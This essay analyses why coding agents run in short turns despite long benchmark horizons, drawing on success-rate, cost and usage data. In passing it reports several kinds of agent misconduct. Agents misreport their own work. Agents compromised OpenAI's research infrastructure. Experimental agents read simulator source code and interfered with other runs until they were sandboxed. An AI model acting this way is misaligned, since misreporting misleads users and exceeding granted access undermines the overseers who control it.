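Developers still hold back from using AI where the stakes are higher. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

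The most common answer on trust was "when I can easily verify the output", and Anthropic's engineers gave a similar rule for choosing what to delegate. Such a rule favours short jobs, even for a developer who has turned off every permission prompt.

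## Do agents succeed at long tasks in real work?

If agents usually fail at long tasks, developers have good reason to give them short ones. A developer loses little more than two minutes when a two-minute turn fails, but may lose an afternoon when a longer run fails, and then more time finding out that it failed. In tests, the best agents complete about half of the tasks that take a person many hours, but those tasks are tidy and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. Better evidence is how often agents complete the long tasks that people give them at work.

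### What OpenAI found among its own researchers

The most direct figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's research staff used coding agents from January to mid-August. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that reviews other agents' sessions, to judge whether delegated tasks succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. The chart of success over time also leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

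Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the size groups, but people still often had to steer the agents. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, has newer figures and an updated method, so the two sets of results don't form one series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates of unassisted success, meaning that the agent completed the task with no human intervention along the way:

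| Human time of the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what the test results suggest. By October, METR had measured models with 50% horizons of 12 hours or more, yet OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

The remaining 54% include some tasks in which the agent succeeded after a researcher stepped in. An agent that gets stuck once in six hours and needs a hint is very different from one that can't do the job. If at least half of all successes need help, the total success rate is at least twice the unassisted rate. For tasks of four to eight hours, that would put the total above 26% in March. It would be above 70% in October if successes still needed help as often, but they probably didn't, because agents had become much better at finishing alone.

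The excluded tasks could change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labeled 100 tasks, 46 of them as successes, and left out another 50 because their outcomes were unclear. The true success rate across all 150 could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Tasks with a clear outcome are more likely to have a test or a measurable result, and agents tend to do better on those, so I suspect the exclusions make the measured success rate too high.

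The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains why the growth is hard to interpret. The researchers changed what they delegated, so the doubling could come from stronger models, better choices about what to hand over, or both. People who trust their agents more may also give them messier work that would take just as long, in which case the doubling would understate how much the models improved.

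OpenAI's summary of its progress sounds more optimistic than these rates warrant. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition also says the system works "under human direction", and a system with a 35% chance of getting through four to eight hours alone depends heavily on that direction.

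### Monitoring a run and writing inference code

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes, between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when working on inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) concludes from this that agents struggle with core software engineering, but that is too broad. Inference code at an AI company is specialised. It has to run very fast on expensive hardware, so a small inefficiency can make an otherwise correct solution fail. A developer adding a settings page to a web app doesn't face that kind of demand. The two rates also cover tasks of all sizes, so if monitoring tasks are smaller, some of the difference comes from size.

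A training run can last for days, so an agent that monitors one may have a very long run time while mostly waiting and doing little work that would challenge a person. The longest runs may therefore come from some of the easiest jobs. Someone who looked only at run times could mistake this waiting for evidence that agents cope well with long tasks.

OpenAI also has some informal evidence on troubleshooting, which colleagues describe as a strength of the agents. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where the questions went instead. High-level planning, by contrast, is still a very small share of what the agents write.

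OpenAI's researchers delegate a great deal to agents that fail or need help on most of their half-day tasks, which suggests that unreliability alone does not keep people from delegating. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though some of the same staff complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Delegating to unreliable agents is easier for these researchers because they are experts who can often tell quickly whether a result is any good, and because their employer pays for the failed attempts.

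### Six hours in theory, twelve minutes in practice?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the task lengths that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. He uses the comparison to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading.

For benchmark performance, Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An extrapolation converts a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon, even for models that METR hasn't measured or that are too strong for its tasks. For real-world performance, Naam uses OpenAI's November data and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

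At the 80% threshold, the horizons extrapolated for each company's own models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that predicts very fast progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, so the gap is widening.

Naam puts the extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. Those estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the same estimates were used for the ratios of 33 and 41, the model-matched horizons are between six and seven hours.

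Naam's twelve minutes is about what the data imply, even with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. I drew a curve of the type METR uses through the two October rates, placing each at the geometric midpoint of its band (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The curve reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. Two points are weak support for a curve, and the 80% estimate is especially uncertain because 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in either band.

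Google's own assessment is similar, though less precise. The main findings in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report for the model, are that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

So the internal numbers seem sound, but the comparison may not be fair. Naam discusses three objections to it in an addendum: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

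The gap also appears in METR's own measurements, without ECI, but it is smaller. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, included an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, which is about 5 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, rather than 33 times. But Opus 4.6 is older than the models that OpenAI's staff used in the autumn. If horizons had kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have reached about 3.6 hours by September, or 18 times OpenAI's figure. Roughly a factor of four in the gap therefore comes from extrapolating beyond what METR measured.

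The ratio can't be accurate to two digits because its measured numerator is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 at the 50% threshold is 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate is "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

Naam says little about Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable success rates, and criticises it for that. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research that its models led. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. METR's outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but Anthropic had METR redact much of the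 most informative evidence.

None of this gives a success rate for a four-hour task. If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that could explain part of the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's results with those of the best models from any company. It could not explain the ratio of 33, because both figures in that ratio come from OpenAI's models.

I think the strongest of the three objections is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, or to fix a bug in a system the agent can't access. No agent or person could succeed at these. If more than a fifth of real tasks are like this, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length, so its 80% horizon is zero.

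Even a smaller share of impossible tasks has a large effect. If 15% of the tasks in each band are impossible, the October success rates among the rest rise to 54% and 41%. The curve through these points has an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes instead of 16, and a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours instead of 2.2. METR largely avoids this problem by using tasks it knows a person can do.

The same effect may explain why the internal horizon has grown so slowly. A curve through the March success rates puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon was 2.6 times as long, while the 80% horizon had grown by only about a quarter. Better models complete more of the possible tasks but still fail the impossible ones, which affect the 80% horizon much more. Naam uses the 80% horizon, which gives the bleakest picture available. But someone deciding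 whether to leave an agent alone for an afternoon may well care more about 80% than about 50%.

METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier may be estimating how long a task would take a researcher who already knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from METR's own repositories to both groups, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates do assume a researcher who knows the code, its 12 minutes would be about 1 to 3.5 of METR's hours, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to roughly 2 to 7. I wouldn't rely on the exact range, because it rests on only four comparisons, but a difference in units can account for a large part of the gap, as it did for the run times.

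Human interventions also widen the gap between agents' success in tests and their measured success in real work. Nobody steps in during a METR test, whereas a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded, because they are impatient or have changed their mind. OpenAI's measure doesn't count that task as an unassisted success.

Naam is therefore right that agents do much worse on real tasks than the benchmark horizons suggest, and that tests that a program can score favour clearly defined work. METR agrees, and Naam credits Kinniment and colleagues with trying to improve on this. The figure of 33 is much less certain. At the 50% threshold, where OpenAI's data need the least extrapolation, the longest tasks in the newest tests take about 40 hours, 18 times the internal horizon of 2.2 hours. Impossible tasks and the difference between insiders and newcomers could plausibly reduce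 that ratio to a low single-digit number.

### How much of the output gets used

OpenAI's success rates are based on a classifier's output. Another measure is how much of the agents' code developers keep. In SWE-chat, a set of logs from open-source developers, the developers kept 59% of the agent-written code in their commits.

Some of the other 41% surely isn't failure. Agents write temporary scripts to test ideas and replace their own first drafts, and a developer may ask for two versions and keep one. But SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely, so the survival rate for all agent-written code is probably lower than 59%.

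Code that passes automated tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments. Many of the rejected changes may have been accepted after one round of feedback.

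That round of feedback appears in the logs as a short follow-up turn. An agent's success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of one-hour tasks but maintainers reject half of what passes, only 40% of its attempts are usable without changes. There may be no task size at which 80% of its attempts would be usable, or even much more than 50%.

Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them when something is wrong. Almost a quarter of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in developers' sessions involved an agent misreporting its own work. In a long piece of work, an unnoticed mistake can invalidate everything built on it. This happened outside software at OpenAI, which released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined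 an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

### What is the best size for a task?

If long tasks often fail and someone has to check the result, it may be more efficient to cut the work into pieces. We can calculate how small the pieces should be for the invented agent from METR's curve, which has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The ratio between these horizons is realistic, since GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted from METR's report in *tdko's Shortform*.

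Suppose a job would take a person four hours, and the agent succeeds at it about 55% of the time. If the user starts again after each failure, the agent needs about 1.8 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.55). It therefore attempts about 7.3 hours' worth of human work to complete four hours' worth.

Now suppose the user splits the job into four one-hour pieces and reviews each before starting the next. The agent succeeds at each piece 80% of the time and needs 1.25 attempts. The whole job takes 4 × 1.25, or 5.0, human-hours' worth of agent work, provided that the reviews catch every failure. For a job of T hours in k equal pieces, the general formula is:

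agent work = T × (1 + (T / (k × T50))^b)

Here b is about 0.86, as before. Splitting the task into more pieces always reduces wasted agent work. But at ten times human speed, the reduction from 7.3 to 5.0 hours saves only about 14 minutes of run time, and the user has to do more reviews, on average 5 for the four pieces compared with 1.8 for the single piece.

The user spends their time on the reviews. Suppose checking takes 6 minutes for every hour the piece would take a person. Each handover also takes a fixed amount of time, because the user has to write the request, remember where things stood and get the program running. The last two columns show the user's total time if this fixed time is 2 minutes or 10 minutes.

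| Pieces | Human time of each | Success per attempt | Agent work (human-hours) | Reviews | User's time, 2-minute handovers | User's time, 10-minute handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 55% | 7.3 | 1.8 | 47 min | 62 min |
| 2 | 2 hours | 69% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 41 min | 64 min |
| 4 | 1 hour | 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40 min | 80 min |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 88% | 4.6 | 9.1 | 46 min | 118 min |
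| 32 | 7.5 minutes | 96% | 4.2 | 33.3 | 92 min | 358 min |

If handovers are quick, the best pieces are those that would take a person one or two hours. If handovers are slow, delegating the whole job at once is best, even though the agent fails 45% of the time, because the user spends about an hour instead of four. The bottom row uses pieces of 7.5 minutes, the amount of human work in a typical 45-second turn at a speed ratio of 10. Pieces that small take more than twice as much of the user's time as one-hour pieces, and with slow handovers the user would be better off writing the code by hand.

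The invented agent may be too reliable, but a less reliable one hardly changes the best way to divide the job, though the job takes more of the user's time. With the curve from OpenAI's October data (50% success at 2.2 hours, 80% at 16 minutes) and 2-minute handovers, the best size for each piece is still about an hour, and the four-hour job takes about 51 minutes of the user's time.

Checking time matters more. Some code takes half as long to check as to write, for instance when it handles payments and has no tests. With 2-minute handovers, reviewing the invented agent's work on such code would take about 3 hours 43 minutes if the user delegated the job in one piece. Delegating would hardly be worth it, since the job takes four hours by hand. In half-hour pieces, reviewing would take about 2 hours 35 minutes. With the curve from OpenAI's data, the best piece length falls to about 20 minutes.

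So an agent's unreliability and the effort of reviewing its work can justify splitting the work into pieces that would each take a human between 20 minutes and two hours. An agent working 10 times as fast as a human would finish each piece in 2 to 12 minutes. That is much shorter than the half hour it would need for a five-hour test task, but still about 3 to 16 times as long as the typical turn.

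The calculation's weakest assumption is probably that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. An agent that fails a task once often fails it again, so someone who keeps restarting the same four-hour job may get nowhere. In such cases, splitting the job helps more than the table suggests, because it shows which part the agent can't do, and the user can then do that part. Splitting may also help less than the table suggests, since a one-hour piece of a project with many interdependent parts is harder than a self-contained one-hour test task. The time horizon doesn't show which of these effects matters more.

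Reviews won't catch every failure. If a reviewer misses one failure in ten, the four-hour job has a 7.6% chance of ending with an unnoticed error when done in one piece, and a 9.4% chance when split into four. Splitting therefore makes the result safer only if the smaller pieces are easier to check, which they usually are. If the reviewer misses only one failure in twenty on those pieces, the chance for the split job falls to 4.8%.

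People who don't want to review the work at all need a much higher success rate. If they require 99%, extrapolating the curve limits the hypothetical agent to tasks that take a human about a minute and a half, which it finishes in about nine seconds. For tasks that take a human 7.5 minutes, the length of the typical turn, the same curve gives 96%, which may be good enough for someone who plans only to glance at the result. But many typical turns are questions, commits and small corrections that would be just as short if the agent never failed, so their length is weak evidence that users are deliberately keeping tasks short to avoid failures.

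## How far do cost and tooling limit a run?

A developer who trusts an agent with a half-day job still has to pay for the run, and the agent has to stay on task for hours and have access to everything the job needs. These requirements don't matter much for a turn of under a minute.

### Why tokens grow faster than tool calls

Companies that sell models through an API charge by the token. A model keeps no memory between calls, so each time the agent acts, the scaffold resends the whole conversation, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of every command.

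If the conversation starts with C tokens and each call adds g more, then n calls process this many tokens:

total = n × C + g × n(n − 1) / 2

Suppose a job starts with a context of 20,000 tokens, and each call processes the whole context and then adds 1,200 tokens to it. Ten calls process 254,000 tokens in total, and 100 calls process 7.9 million, about 31 times as many.

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports on Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who ran about 100 Codex agents at once on an open-source project. In 30 days they made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, mainly with GPT-5.5, which came to $1,305,088.81 at API prices. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, almost the same as in the invented 100-call run, and a million tokens cost $2.16 on average. At that price, the ten-call run costs 55 cents and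 the 100-call run costs $17.

This flat rate is a simplification, because providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, and more for text the model writes. Rereading accounts for a larger share of the tokens in a long run, so the run's average price per token should be lower.

Rereading would become very expensive if the conversation grew without limit. After 400 calls, the invented run would have processed 104 million tokens and cost $224. Coding agents avoid this by summarising the conversation when it gets too long, which they have to do anyway because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. If a summary brings the conversation back to 20,000 tokens after every 100 calls, the 400 calls cost about $69. With regular summaries, cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

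### The price of an hour

An hour of work by one of Steinberger's agents cost about $18 if all of them ran around the clock, and more if they were sometimes idle.

Other sources give both lower and higher hourly rates. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents alone in a simulated world for up to 30 hours at a time. They spent about $8,000, some of it on cheaper models, for roughly 1,100 agent-hours and some short tests, or about $7 an hour. In SWE-chat, the median cost of 100 committed lines divided by the median time they took is $10 to $15 an hour.

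An agent-hour seems to cost much more inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. A tenth of researchers therefore used at least $7,000 and another four tenths used at least $600, so the average was at least $940. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so an agent-hour cost at least $38. In October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and the same calculation gives at least $71 an hour. Newer models, more reasoning or more subagents could explain the increase.

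| Run | At $7 an hour | At $18 an hour | At $71 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Claude Code turn, 45 seconds | $0.09 | $0.23 | $0.89 |
| Five-hour task at a speed ratio of 10, 30 minutes | $3.50 | $9 | $36 |
| Rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode, 14 hours | $98 | $252 | $994 |
| Longest MirrorCode run, 19 days | $3,200 | $8,200 | $32,000 |

Machine time also adds to the cost. Building and testing a web app on an ordinary computer adds little, and the agent uses no tokens while it waits for the tests. In AI research, however, an agent's experiments can need many expensive chips, and OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit.

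For a company, these prices can hardly explain why agents stop after 45 seconds. At $50 an hour, a developer costs $250 for a five-hour task, while an agent's attempt costs between $3.50 and $36. Even if half the attempts fail, the tokens are cheap compared with the developer's time, including the time spent checking the result.

People who pay for their own subscription usually get a capped amount of usage for a flat monthly fee. At Steinberger's rate, $20 would buy a little over an hour of agent work per month, so a provider with a plan at that price has to limit usage or lose money on heavy users. An agent that reaches the cap has to stop, even mid-task, and the cap may also lead people to ration their requests. But caps can hardly explain why a typical turn is so short, since such a turn uses only about 23 cents' worth of tokens at the same rate.

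### Does it cost more to let the agent write everything?

Baumann and colleagues calculated what agents cost per 100 lines of committed code in SWE-chat. The median was $2.71 when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, $0.92 when the person and the agent shared the work, and $1.33 when the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other help. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything also used about three times as many tokens per line as shared sessions and took 10.7 minutes per 100 lines, compared with 5.5. The cost difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and the subject of the project.

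Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push toward full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, the comparison of cost per 100 committed lines favours shared work, because lines that people write count towards the 100 but add no token cost. Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average. If that is an average over sessions, they wrote about 42% of the lines in shared sessions, and the cost per 100 agent-written lines in those sessions was roughly $2.20, not far below the $2.71 for full autonomy. This is only approximate, because the costs are medians and the shares are averages, but most of the threefold difference may come from including human-written lines in the count.

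The token bill also doesn't include the cost of later repairs. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for work shared between agents and people and 0.12 for code written by people. One serious flaw could easily cost more than all the tokens in a project. The $1.79 difference between the two medians is too small, compared with that cost or a developer's pay, to be a reason for working in short steps.

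### Spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's November report puts token use in October at $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 for the top tenth. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 and $5.75 million a year. The higher figure is what an outside customer would pay, although Udinmwen calls it a compute bill. OpenAI probably spends less because it runs the models itself, and the researchers pay nothing.

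Median spending quadrupled in about two months. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis of the same kind of spending.

Spending grew this fast even though AI was getting cheaper. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for software. If it does, a run that costs $36 today will cost less than $3 in a year for the same quality. OpenAI's researchers have evidently had agents do much more work instead of saving the money.

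Few employers could pay $23,000 a day per employee. But one agent working for 24 hours at $71 an hour costs about $1,700, so bills that large must come from many agents or unusually expensive settings. Price therefore limits how much agent work a company can buy in total much more than how long one agent works before it stops.

### Staying active for hours

Summaries keep a long run affordable, but each one discards detail. An agent may forget why it rejected an approach and try it again, or lose an instruction the user gave at the start.

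Cloos and colleagues also had trouble keeping agents active during long runs. They gave 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 30 hours each on a simulated island. Each agent had a body, with blocks to stack and hills to climb, and was told to be curious but given no task. The model often ended its turn with a message that it was done, so a program replied each time with a request to continue. Even with automatic summaries, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing.

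To address this, the researchers restarted each agent every hour. Five minutes before each restart, the agent received a message asking it to update its notes, which it kept in two files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The new session began with an empty conversation, a one-line summary of each past event and the full knowledge file.

The notes preserved useful techniques, and agents with 30 hours of experience generally did better on later building tasks than agents without it. But the notes also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded as a fact that a rock could not be placed, and discovered the mistake only when it tried again at a greater height. When the researchers deleted a false belief from an agent's notes, the agent performed better. Similarly, a coding agent that wrongly notes that a project's tests don't work could skip them in every later session.

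Unlike agents on a software project, the agents on the island had no task, and they may have run out of ideas. In MirrorCode, an agent with a clear goal and tests to measure its progress worked for 19 days without human help. Agents can therefore stay active for more than a few hours, at least when they can tell what remains to be done. Cloos and colleagues expect their workarounds to become unnecessary as agents improve.

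### Access and testing

An agent can also stop because it lacks a password, or because it can't run the program it is changing. In Anthropic's February study, about a third of the stops Claude initiated were to ask for credentials, access, test results or other diagnostic details. Claude probably asked for some of the test results because it couldn't run the test itself, as with a phone app that needs a real phone or a payment system that only works with live accounts.

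A better setup might prevent many of these stops even if the model didn't improve, though only the user would have seen some of the details Claude asked for.

Companies often have good reasons to withhold access. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers (isolated environments for programs). It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and some training dropped sharply while teams adapted. On a much smaller scale, some of the island agents in early tests read the simulator's source code or interfered with other runs, until Cloos and colleagues confined each one to its own sandbox. Restrictions like these make it safer to leave an agent unsupervised, but they also increase the number of jobs it can't finish without help.

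### Built for long runs, or for short ones

Some products now include what Cloos and colleagues had to build themselves. Codex's goal mode lets a user set an objective that the agent keeps working toward instead of stopping after each reply. Background cloud agents run on the provider's computers, so a run doesn't end when the user closes their laptop. Codex can also start work on a schedule. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a daily automation, such as a morning briefing, that takes one click to set up.

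*Skills* supply knowledge the agent lacks. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that the agent can use whenever the job comes up. A team might write one that explains how to release a new version of its app, including which tests to run first and whom to notify. Without it, the user has to explain the procedure every time or answer questions partway through. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. In SWE-chat, agents used a skill in 28% of Claude Code sessions.

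A skill can make a run longer because the agent needs to ask fewer questions, or make it shorter because the agent no longer has to work out the procedure. Neither dataset shows which effect is larger.

Many builders deliberately keep agents on short runs. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies of agents in many industries for *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025). They found that 68% of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Builders preferred simple designs that they could control, and named reliability as their biggest challenge.

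Ten steps is close to the average number of actions Claude Code takes per prompt, although the two studies may not count steps in the same way. Most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied were not coding agents, and all of them predate the models of 2026. Still, the finding shows that a short run can be a design decision, because an agent built to hand over to a person after ten steps will stop there even if its model could have continued for another hundred.

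### OpenAI's staff and everyone else

If price and tooling keep runs short, people with unlimited usage and good tools should use agents differently. Johnston and colleagues' Codex study allows a rough test of this because it covers three groups using the same product.

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of account | Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan | Business or Enterprise plan | Internal, with no limit on quantity |
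| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among active users of ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Used a skill in the past week, among active Codex users | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

OpenAI's staff also have far more agent run time per day than either outside group. Johnston and colleagues argue that people with the same model would use it in similar ways if only its ability mattered. The large differences in use suggest that circumstances matter a great deal.

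But the comparison can't show which circumstances account for the difference in daily run time. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, know the models unusually well, work on closely related systems, get training, share skills with colleagues and have an employer that wants them to use agents. They also use Codex more for research and engineering operations, while organisational users concentrate on writing and understanding code. Any of these differences could raise daily run time. The outside groups are also selected in different ways, since the fewer than 1% of individuals who use Codex are probably much keener than the average employee whose company provides it.

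Unlimited use was evidently not enough on its own to get every department at OpenAI to adopt Codex. In January 2026, Codex already produced more than half of the engineers' AI-generated text, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. By early April, Codex's share of AI-generated text in such departments had reached about 20%, and within another month it was about 75%. The rise coincided with training sessions and regular feedback on how staff used the tool. Training may have caused it, but better models and a new desktop app arrived during the same months.

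Data from the two outside groups also suggest that price is not the main cause. Employees rarely pay for their own business accounts, yet they were only slightly more likely than individual users to use skills, and about two thirds of each group never ran two agents at once. This evidence is weak because business plans can have limits too.

A cleaner test would raise the usage limits of randomly chosen users and leave everything else the same. It would also need to record the length of each turn, not just the daily totals that Johnston and colleagues published. Even with no limits, the median employee who used Codex on 11 June had 2.5 hours of agent run time that day, so something other than the price of tokens must have kept that person's total down.

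## Is the gap closing, and does it show unused capability?

The gap is widening for the typical turn. The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds from autumn 2025 to February 2026, and the medians in SWE-chat suggest that it has not grown since. Meanwhile, time horizons kept doubling, most recently about every 3.6 months. The longest tasks agents could manage grew from five hours in late 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, or from 400 to 3,200 times the length of a 45-second turn. This ratio is crude because it ignores how fast agents work.

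### One autumn of growth in the longest turns

For a while, the longest turns grew at close to the pace of the time horizons. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That is an increase of at least 80% in about 100 days, or a doubling roughly every four months.

Then it fell to about 42 minutes by mid-February. Anthropic guesses at two causes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second guess is right, hobby projects probably also helped produce the January peak. Measured from late September to mid-February, the doubling time is about six months instead of four.

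Later data show no clear return to growth. In Jellyfish Research's data from client companies, the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes for two months in spring 2026. The figure for its successor, Opus 4.7, rose briefly above 150 minutes among early adopters and settled near 90 by late April. These levels are higher than Anthropic's partly because they include idle time. In SWE-chat, the figure for January to September 2026 was 55 minutes. If Anthropic's figure had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached three hours by September. But nobody has published a series that follows the same users through the whole year and measures time the same way throughout, so slower growth could have gone unnoticed.

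Jellyfish Research used METR's older doubling time of seven months to predict that agents would run much longer by the end of 2026, for up to four hours on a single task. This confuses the time a person would need for the task with the time the agent would run. The number may still turn out about right, because an agent ten times as fast as a person would need four hours for a task that takes a person 40 hours.

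### Daily run time

The total time that agents work for each person has grown faster, at least at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues report that the 99th percentile of daily Codex run time among OpenAI staff rose by nearly 88% after 7 April 2026, in data that end on 11 June. Over their sample period, which appears to be the same nine weeks, that percentile rose by about 50% among individual users and 25% among organisational users.

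| Measure | Growth | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Longest Claude Code turns (99.9th percentile), late September to early January | At least 80% | 4 months |
| Daily Codex run time (99th percentile), OpenAI staff | 88% | 2.3 months |
| Daily Codex run time (99th percentile), individual users | 50% | 3.7 months |
| Daily Codex run time (99th percentile), organisational users | 25% | 6.6 months |
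| METR time horizon, latest estimate | | 3.6 months |

At OpenAI, daily run time grew faster than time horizons. It grew about as fast as time horizons among individual users, and more slowly among organisational users. A doubling time calculated from nine weeks of data could change a lot with another month of data.

These percentiles describe heavy users. Lower percentiles at OpenAI grew proportionally faster but added fewer hours.

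The rise continued after June. According to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did before June, but 3.1 times as many by mid-August. The Rundown AI describes October's average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher as an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half a workday.

None of this shows that single runs became longer, because daily run time adds up all of a person's turns, including those that overlap.

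### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic infers a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The longest turns lengthened smoothly during the autumn rise, but they should have jumped with each new model if autonomy depended only on the models' abilities. Anthropic concludes that other factors contributed, such as power users' growing trust in the tool, more ambitious tasks, and improvements to Claude Code. If turns can lengthen without a better model, the existing model must have had some unused ability.

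Anthropic also looked at how its own staff use Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

### Would a better model have caused a jump?

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's chart plots a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden change over a week. People also take time to respond to a new model. At the companies in the second Cursor study, developers took four to six weeks to start giving better models more complex tasks. If new models arrive every couple of months and each has a similar delayed effect, those effects overlap and produce a fairly steady slope, even if better models cause all of the change.

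Some readings of the data do include jumps. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes the same chart as dipping when the user base doubled and rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6, while Anthropic mentions only the decline. The spike for Opus 4.7 in Jellyfish's data is a clearer jump, although the first people to try a new model are probably the most likely to give it large tasks.

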